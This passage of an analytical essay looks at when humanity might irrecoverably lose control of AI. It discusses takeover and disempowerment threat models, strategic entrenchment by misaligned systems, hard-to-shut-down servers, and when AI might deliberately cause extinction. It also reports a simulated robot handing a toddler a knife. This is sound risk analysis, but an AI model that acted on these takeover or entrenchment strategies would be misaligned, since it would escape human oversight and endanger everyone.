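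Suppose *c* is 0.025 per year and *m* is 0.02. With no destruction, the species occupies 20% of the patches. If someone then clears 30% of the patches at random, the formula gives −10%, so the species will die out. But immediately after the clearance it still occupies 14% of the original patches, and a hundred years later about 8%. A visitor during that century would see plenty of living populations and might well conclude that the species had survived the clearance.

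Tilman, an ecologist at the University of Minnesota, drew the same conclusion about real species. Down To Earth's *Doomed to extinction* (1994) reported his warning that some species that seemed to be doing well might be doomed within about a century, "even if their remaining habitat is preserved". The warning does not cover restoring lost habitat. In the example above, replanting half of the cleared patches would reduce *D* to 15%, and the species would settle at 5%. The point of no return was therefore the day of the clearance for people who can only protect the remaining habitat, but it comes much later for people who can replant.

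Extinction debt shows that a species can be doomed long before it dies out, but not how likely such a delay is with AI. The model is simple even as ecology, since it covers only one kind of habitat and many species live in several. Unlike a cleared field, which does not resist replanting, a misaligned AI might use any delay to take away the options that people still had.

### Before any AI holds power

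In all of Kokotajlo's examples, people still run the governments, companies and armies when the point of no return arrives. They can hold elections, pass laws and switch off individual machines, but they can no longer change where events are heading. The point of no return is therefore separate from the loss of control, though both could happen on the same day. If everything depended on one struggle that either side might win, *V* could fall from 50% in the morning to zero by night.

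For humanity as a whole, the point of no return can't come after an irrecoverable loss of control. Once that has happened, the chance of regaining control is negligible, so *V* must already be below any sensible threshold. Defining the point for a smaller group or a shorter list of actions can make the date earlier but not later. A loss of control that people can still reverse may come before the point of no return, for example if an AI has locked the staff out of a country's hospitals and power stations but engineers have a good chance of getting back in.

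Extinction has its own point of no return, which might come later. People who have no chance of regaining control might still be able to affect whether they survive.

*AI timelines and points of no return* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, makes a related distinction between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off in theory, but too little geopolitical will remains to do so. According to the essay, the soft point is likely to come first and to be about as hard to reverse. A commenter gave a small example of how people become attached to AI systems. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users because people liked it.

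Another commenter asked how there could be no return from a lack of political will, which comes and goes. The commenter suggested that China's leader might decide somebody had to stop superintelligence, or that mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power. The author answered that the soft point comes only when so much is captive to AI that no independent will to govern is left. That answer fits the definition above, because *V* includes the chance that governments now reluctant to act will change their minds. It stays low only if they are unlikely to do so in time.

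Even if voters did turn against AI, they could do so too late. The commenter who suggested this possibility also admitted that four years, the wait for an election in some countries, is like infinity at the present pace. By the time people wanted to switch the systems off, the systems might be able to prevent it.

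## How control could be lost for good while everyone is alive

People could lose control of AI permanently without a single death. The argument that this could happen early has four premises:

1. AI systems become much better than people at strategy and research.
2. People give these systems wide access to money, computers, institutions and weapons, or the systems gain it for themselves.
3. Some of the systems are misaligned.
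4. People can't correct this in time.

If all four are true, humanity irrecoverably loses control.

None of the premises involves robots or mass death. Governments, banks and armies exercise power mostly by giving instructions that other people carry out. An AI system that determined those instructions could have people do its physical work for as long as it needed them. A coup similarly succeeds when officials and soldiers start taking orders from someone new, and nearly everyone in the country usually survives.

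In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first premise. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. In chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, because speed matters so much, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

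To the extent that strategy and research turn out to be like chess, a person who works with an AI system adds nothing to its plans, and someone who signs them off is in charge only formally. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Yet in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They thought at the time that the field was nowhere close. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, which is still some way from designing its own successor but makes their concession more relevant.

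*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the impacts of AI may be gradual "at first" but objects to concluding from this that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because both sides would expect a slow start, so seeing one wouldn't show which side is right about what comes later.

### A sudden seizure of power

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity even if they were no smarter than people. He sets aside why they would try. He assumes only that an AI can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it.

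So whoever trains the first one can run a huge number of copies. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy then needs 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used for training could also run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own figure is several hundred million, based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

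The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI developer will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. The last figure is about a thousandth of Karnofsky's, though he was imagining the mid-2030s.

Karnofsky stipulates that his AI systems act together, and that is why they would win. Numbers alone wouldn't be enough, since the most populous countries haven't always ruled the rest. He compares the AI systems to a population planning a revolution. Rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then rise together when they see a real chance. There might be warning signs, but people can go from peace to fighting very quickly. Before rising up, the AI systems would need servers that nobody could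 shut down, for instance on property belonging to human allies or under the protection of a friendly government. With such a base, they might not have to conquer anyone at first, just as many small countries are safe today because attacking them isn't worth the losses.

Two things would make such a seizure irreversible. First, people could not recall every copy of the AI systems. This would not be enough by itself, since humanity can tolerate a weak AI agent that nobody can ever fully delete. Second, the AI systems would have better weapons than all the remaining human forces, so people could not get near the machines that mattered.

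People can cut the power to AI systems, but someone has to decide to do it soon enough and in enough countries. Data centres also depend on people for cooling and a steady supply of chips. Karnofsky agrees that this dependence would make things harder for the AI systems, and that attacks on a few places where most of the servers are could drastically reduce their numbers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI work on demand. The two MIRI researchers want governments to start building one, because it doesn't yet exist. Their plan relies heavily on monitoring the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

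In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan doubted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that controls of this kind could last. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and rival states can match the best models within months. They were writing about keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, and they would prefer that governments work on making society more resilient instead. But if they are right, it would also be difficult to switch off every dangerous system in an emergency, because there would be many of them, run by many different people. The objection that people can always cut the power is stronger if Barnett and Scher are right about chips.

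### Bargains instead of battles

Another objection is that AI systems would have little reason to fight. War is destructive and risky, and two sides that know their relative strength can usually find a settlement that both prefer. Critics of takeover scenarios point out that, in the standard economic models of war, this holds even if the two sides share no values and differ in strength.

Suppose people and AI systems are in dispute over 100 units of resources, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting a war. A side that expects to win with probability *p* can expect 100*p* − 10 from fighting, and will accept any settlement worth more. If both sides think the AI systems have a 90% chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to the AI systems and nothing to the people. Any deal that gives the AI systems between 80 and 100 is better for both sides than war.

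The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about the odds of winning a war. If the AI systems think they would win 99% of the time, they will hold out for 89 of the 100 units. If people put their own chances at 50%, they will hold out for 40. The demands add up to 129, which is more than there is to share. People have never fought a war against AI, so they could easily be that wrong about their chances.

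A deal also has to last. If AI systems will be far stronger in ten years, they could demand new terms then, and people who foresee this have less reason to sign. Those who expect compromise answer that AI systems would also want stable laws, because each generation of AI will become obsolete and would be safer where the strong don't rob the weak. Human societies could seize the savings of everyone over eighty, but they don't, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. But the historical record is mixed. Communist governments took land from landlords, who consumed a lot and produced little, and people might be in the same position in an economy run by AI systems.

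Even if this objection succeeds, it is mainly an argument against violence. AI systems could also gain control peacefully, by selling their work, obeying the law and becoming so rich that they own nearly everything, while people live on pensions and investments. If people could never change this arrangement, and the AI systems could use their wealth to decide everything important, humanity would have irrecoverably lost control. Trade and compromise would then make a long interval between loss of control and extinction more likely, but wouldn't do much to prevent the loss itself. To prevent it, people would have to strike a bargain early, while they still had enough to offer in exchange for a lasting veto over the things that matter most.

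### Rivals that check one another

Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would act together is open to doubt. If several developers have models of about the same ability, an AI that tried to seize power would face equally capable others, some of them working for people. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest building such checks deliberately, with simpler and more reliable AI systems supervising more capable ones. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems does not help if they collectively have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of each side. His critics see no reason why the conflict should be between AI and humanity, and expect alliances that include both people and AI systems.

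Rivalry between AI systems offers less protection if they would go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose five systems watch one another, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all five are misaligned is 0.001% if the individual chances are independent, but 10% if the five are copies of one model. Systems from different companies presumably fall somewhere between, since the companies use similar training methods on similar data. The number of competing developers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection their rivalry offers.

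A balance of power among AI systems would not necessarily leave people in charge, because the systems could agree to divide control among themselves. In the eighteenth century, no great power in Europe could dominate the others, yet Prussia, Austria and Russia agreed to divide up Poland.

### Entrenchment in trusted roles

People could legally give misaligned AI systems control, so the systems might never need to seize it. A bank could let an AI system decide who gets credit, a ministry could have one draft its regulations, and an army could use one to plan its logistics, all with human approval. A misaligned system that plans ahead has good reason to do such a job well, since it would lose the position if it did the work badly. By the time its goals conflict with its employers' goals, the people who used to do the work may have retired.

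*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how politicians might rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and even explain existing law. Elections and oversight boards would continue, but a board that wanted to investigate the systems might find their decisions too complex to review without more AI.

Dependence on AI is the first reason this route is hard to reverse. A country that relies on AI to run its power grid, payments and food distribution can't switch the systems off without hurting its own people, and the harm would grow as people lost the skills to do this work themselves. Institutions are bad at replacing even tools they know to be outdated. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, at enormous cost. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that institutions adopt new technology slowly, but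 it is equally good evidence that they are slow to give up old technology.

The second way control could be lost for good is through captured institutions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry's growth. Employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers would join the industry's owners in defending it, and the bloc would have a great deal of money and political influence. These people would be protecting their jobs, so no AI system would have to persuade or threaten them.

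Narayanan and Kapoor, however, argue that businesses have strong reasons to keep AI under control and many ways to do it. They can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They say poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Steamboat and meatpacking companies also once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made them bear the cost.

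This argument is convincing for careless systems, whose mistakes show up early. When a driverless car crashes, everyone can see it, and the regulator can revoke the company's licence. A misaligned system that performs well for years gives customers and regulators nothing to react to. Limits on its access would still restrict the damage, but only if its owners kept them when removing them would be more profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. They also think that if a person must approve every decision, usually either the person starts approving them without proper checks or the system loses out to a less safe one.

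Their essay has a larger gap, which they acknowledge. It excludes military AI because the capabilities are classified and the dynamics unusual. But armies can give an AI system access to weapons, and an army that adds safeguards has to worry about an enemy that no regulator can restrain. Even if businesses controlled their AI perfectly, the armed forces might still make the second premise true.

### Gradual disempowerment

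Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions, because the economy, culture and the state would stop depending on people. Their argument therefore doesn't rely on the third premise.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and the institutions need people to function. They think the second reason matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. People mostly have money because companies need their work, and that money is why companies mostly make things people want.

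AI could break this link by doing the work instead. When earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved on to others, but AI may be able to do the new tasks too. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI was about to make unnecessary, so human abilities could decline even before AI could do the work. The early signs might be encouraging. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

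Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Rulers who live on oil revenue already have less need to listen to their citizens, and rulers who lived on taxes from AI companies might have even less. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders, and police may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated police force would remove that restraint, and could also break up a rebellion before it began. Culture has also been restrained, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that spread among AI systems would not need human followers to survive.

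Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, with good public services and little crime, while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In the absolute case, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only the absolute case threatens lives directly, but humanity could permanently lose control in the relative case.

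This would be a loss of control without a takeover. Every company might control its own AI systems while nobody controlled what the systems did together, just as each driver in a traffic jam controls a car but none can get the traffic moving. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. Such a loss would therefore be hard to date, even in hindsight.

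Competition makes the process hard to reverse, because whoever stops falls behind. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One keeps people in charge of its decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other hands them over to AI and grows by 15%. After twenty years the second company is about six times as large as the first. This can happen even if neither its managers nor its customers wanted people to lose influence. Countries face the same pressure, and one that falls far enough behind may also be unable to defend itself.

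Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on one institution to rescue another only shifts the burden. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

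Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this story too smooth. He objects that it includes only feedback that makes things worse and treats people as onlookers. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI, and opponents of the technology have since gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI exists. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls the economy more tightly.

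He is probably right that people would resist. But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues' argument can still hold if people resist, as long as those who do fall behind. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions work because soldiers can change sides, so both become less effective as AI takes over the work and the policing. People who rebel only once they are badly off might therefore be too late.

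The differences between countries are a more serious problem for the argument. Humanity has lost control for good only if no society anywhere can win it back, and one large country that kept people in charge might be enough. Its economy would grow more slowly, but a poor country can still be hard to conquer if, like North Korea, it has nuclear weapons. Whether such a country could hold out depends on how large a military advantage AI gives the others, which nobody knows yet. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, for example by taxing AI revenues or requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work poorly unless most countries adopt them.

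### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

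In her illustration, set in 2040, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Each problem might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

A toy calculation shows why the trigger can be ordinary. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 10 units, and a typical crisis measures 4. If AI-related disruptions reduce that capacity by 1 unit a year, the society will survive a typical crisis in each of the first five years. By the seventh year its capacity is 3, and it collapses under the same crisis. Investigators might blame that crisis, although by then almost any other would also have caused the collapse.

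Kasirzadeh's scenario is slow, like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the two differ in what happens to institutions. Under gradual disempowerment, institutions keep running and may even thrive, but without serving people. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, they fall apart and might bring down the AI systems with them, in which case any survivors would no longer be under AI control.

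Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is still useful for dating a loss of control. A sudden seizure of control is decisive, and a historian could probably date it to within a week. Entrenchment is accumulative, but it could still end with a triggering event. For example, a newly elected government might order its ministries to stop using AI systems and discover that nobody can carry out the order. People might remember that as the day they lost control, even though their last good chance to keep it was years earlier. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag because societies can partly recover from one disruption before the next arrives, so a good year would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

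The routes can also combine. AI systems that already ran the payment networks and planned the army's logistics would need far less strength to seize power than the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's scenario, which started with only an internet connection.

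## Why AI systems in control might still need people

Even if no one could correct AI systems any longer, the systems could still stop running soon after the people who maintain their infrastructure died. People keep the power grid going, repair the cooling systems in data centres and make the chips. As long as that is true, AI systems that had taken control for good would have a selfish reason to keep at least some people alive. The time between loss of control and extinction therefore depends partly on how quickly machines could take over this work.

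### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that no longer depends on people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the machinery the systems would need, such as chips, power plants, factories and robots.

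Without people, AI systems would first have to keep their power on. Robots would have to run the power stations, repair the lines and replace every part that wore out. To grow, the systems could first make their own code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. After using up those gains, they would need more hardware, which would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

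An AI might know how to run every power plant in the world, but if people still did the work by hand and there were few robots, it could not keep the plants running after those people died. Cotra expects this gap between ability and deployment to last a couple of years at most, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and is already automating as much of its own research as it can.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation. AI production reaches "adequacy" when machines can keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people. At "supremacy", production would speed up if the people left, just as a chess computer does better without a human partner. Self-sufficient AI could exist well before supremacy. But AI systems that had only just reached adequacy might lose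 95% of their output if everyone died, so they would have good reason to delay killing people even if they cared nothing for them.

### An earliest date for deliberate extinction

AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. They would avoid this if their goals required them to keep running, as most ambitious goals do. The earliest such systems would deliberately cause human extinction is therefore roughly when AI becomes self-sufficient.

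The date is only rough because the systems could manage without a complete industrial base on the day people died, as long as they could finish building one before their existing equipment wore out. For example, they could survive if their chips and spare parts would last five years and their robots could build the missing factories in three. Stockpiling could therefore make the date earlier.

The argument does not place the same limit on losing control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical jobs. Slave owners also depended on the people they controlled. Being indispensable gives workers power only if they can collectively refuse to work, which would be difficult if AI systems controlled their pay, their food and the police.

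In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra described how AI systems might stop depending on people. She said AI will probably outperform the best human experts at any job that someone can do remotely in the early 2030s. Such systems could have people build robots for them, and perhaps a year or two later the robots could do all the work of making more AI. She thinks the systems would pursue this whether or not they had already taken over. If they took control at the start of the process, they would still need people for that year or two.

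### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on robots for years. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of that happening within twenty years is less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

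Lee's main reason is his experience with delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small robots brought people lunch. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profits held them back. Others have been expecting robots too soon for decades. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) think the robots are coming this time, but they acknowledge earlier predictions that failed. Their paper, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised a robot in every household by 2020.

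Lee and Cotra disagree about what is holding humanoid robots back. Lee points to the body, especially the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. Cotra thinks the larger problem is the "brain", as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

Recent progress favours Cotra on this point. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index of how well AI controls robots. By that measure, relative ability grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in the next three months. The two best systems are now general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, rather than systems designed for robots. Robot hands can't have improved much in three months, so most of the gain must have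 come from better control. The designer of a test for humanoid robots admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had assumed inserting a key or spreading peanut butter required a sense of force. A robotics company managed both using only cameras and more video demonstrations.

Robots are still a long way from running a chip factory. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could navigate and handle objects when they supervised a pretrained controller. When Bhamidipaty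 and colleagues put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot, the models often misunderstood their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, though the experimenters had designed the situations to provoke failures.

Results from real robots are uneven too. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reports that humanoids running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But the job was to move metal brackets from bulk bins into the right containers, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google had not disclosed how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. Tasks that need nimble fingers are harder. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a robot running the previous version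 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag and 36% of attempts to screw a bulb in.

None of these tests measures durability, which is Lee's other main worry. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Repairs matter even if labour is free, because they would take up robots' time. If a robot breaks down after a week's work and fixing it takes another robot a day, repairs use up a seventh of all robot labour. If fixing it takes a week, the robots can do nothing but repair one another. Better AI might design sturdier joints or quicker repairs, but people would have to run the machines for a long time to find out whether these worked.

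Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

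Lee's example also involves a sudden disappearance that nobody has prepared for. AI systems in control could choose when to dispense with people, and until then they could watch the specialists at work, question them and practise. Tacit knowledge might give people several more years, but it is unlikely to protect them indefinitely.

They also differ over whether anyone has enough reason to automate the work. Lee doubts that removing the staff from a chip factory would make it run much faster, and he assumes that machines already do most of the routine jobs. Cotra replies that the main benefit of automation would be more factories, since trained workers are scarce and AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that the incentive may be weaker further up the supply chain, in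 mines and at companies that make minor components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work there.

Whether automation is profitable matters only while people decide what to build. A mining company won't pay a million dollars to eliminate a job that costs it $20,000 a year, but AI systems in control might, if that job were one of the last that kept them dependent on people. Lee's doubts about incentives are therefore a better reason to expect slow automation before a loss of control than after one.

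### From tens of millions of people to a few thousand

Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute this. Nobody has done a proper count, which would have to include people whose jobs don't involve computers, such as miners, line repairers and the farmers who feed them.

The number of people needed could fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work while a few thousand people handle the tasks robots can't do. These people would need no expertise, because they could wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee agrees that a society in which AI directs people like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace them. But he thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered across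 the world. If a mine in Chile has one job that robots can't do, somebody has to be there to do it.

The number of workers AI systems would need matters because a small workforce is much easier to obtain. If they needed 40 million, about one living person in 200 would have to cooperate. Opponents could try to organise a strike, and a modest share of the workers might be enough to cause blackouts. If the systems needed 8,000, they would have to find only one person in a million. Some people would probably volunteer, out of conviction or for money, and armed robots could guard the rest. For this reason, Cotra considers it very important whether the number is a million, 100,000 or 1,000.

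If the number of people AI systems need kept falling, most people would become dispensable long before everyone did. Systems that needed only 8,000 workers could let the other eight billion people die and still keep running. Those workers might be safe only until robots could do their jobs.

### Building a hundred million robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer if production doubles every year. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and multiply their output by *g* each year after that, the total after *n* years is

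10,000 × (*gⁿ* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

| Annual growth in output | Total after five years | Total passes 100 million in |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 310,000 | the 14th year |
| Fourfold | 3.4 million | the 8th year |
| Eightfold | 47 million | the 6th year |

A hundred million is a round number rather than a known threshold. Robots that never slept could each work about four times as many hours as a person with a forty-hour week, so fewer might be enough. Frequent breakdowns would raise the number needed.

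Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, the fourfold annual rate in the table. They warn against relying on that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work. American production of tanks and of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year in the Second World War, but none of the surges they examined came near eightfold.

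Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expanded. They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output reached that higher range and then doubled every year, the total number of humanoids would pass 100 million three or four years later.

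The estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, and it mostly leaves out robots that build other robots. AI systems in control would probably manage the work better and make more use of such robots. But they would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive, so going from thousands of robots to 100 million within a year this way looks very unlikely.

### An industrial explosion

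Once robots can build robots, the size of the human workforce no longer limits production. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, interviewed the physicist Damon Binder about what would follow. Its *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes an economy that doubles roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it uses. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the economy itself produces, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. With 2017 production methods, output doubles in about a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because it consumes about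 four fifths of what it makes and would not have the workers to staff extra factories if it invested more.

Better methods would make growth faster still. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. At four months, output would grow eightfold in a year, as in the fastest row of the table. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspected that advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck, but on reflection thought they were unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth.

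These growth rates are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the build-up to take longer, since the world has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. That delay would probably affect the length of the interval more than whether the later doublings took four months or twelve.

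Rapid growth alone would not make AI self-sufficient. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people replaced by machines elsewhere could do the remaining tasks. That is a good answer to the claim that a few tasks that are hard to automate would stop rapid growth. But if everyone died, nobody would do those tasks, and the whole economy might stop. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people keep the rest, so he could accept much of Binder's forecast and still think AI would need people for decades. Binder thinks AI would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time production had grown twentyfold.

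### Doing without factories

AI systems might not need 100 million robots. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems could direct laboratory workers to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might use common elements, such as carbon and oxygen, and multiply within hours, as bacteria do.

Living things show that self-replication doesn't require a worldwide supply chain. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and imagines using similar creatures to grow biological robots that build ordinary mines and factories. A kilogram of flies that doubled every two days would become more than 100 million tonnes in 74 days. Real flies would run out of food long before that, so the calculation shows only that copying speed need not be the constraint.

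Nobody knows how to make anything like this run a computer or build a power plant. Lee grants that sufficiently clever AI would probably find a way, but he thinks developing such a different kind of technology might take decades. Cotra is less willing to rule out a short path. If she is right, people could stop being indispensable after a few laboratory discoveries, while the world still had few robots.

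### When dependence would not protect people

The case for an earliest date assumes that the AI systems need to keep running. A system might instead have a goal it could finish. If its only goal were a high score on a task that ended on Friday, it would lose nothing if it stopped running on Saturday. Such a system would rarely have a reason to kill everyone, but if it did, the prospect of the power grid failing without people would not deter it.

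AI systems could also wrongly believe that they no longer needed people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining humans are. Even small risks of failure would add up. If the AI systems' survival depended on 10,000 separate tasks and they had a 99.99% chance of managing each one, they would have only a 37% chance of managing them all, assuming the failures were independent. Careful systems would therefore wait, or test themselves by running whole regions without human help. Systems that skipped these precautions might kill everyone and then break down.

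A system that people could still switch off might not be able to wait until it no longer needed them. If it expected to be shut down within the month, even a poor chance of surviving without people might seem better than none. This danger is greatest while control is still contested. Once AI systems had irrecoverable control, people could no longer threaten to shut them down, so the systems would have less reason to hurry, though they might still hurry because of a rival AI.

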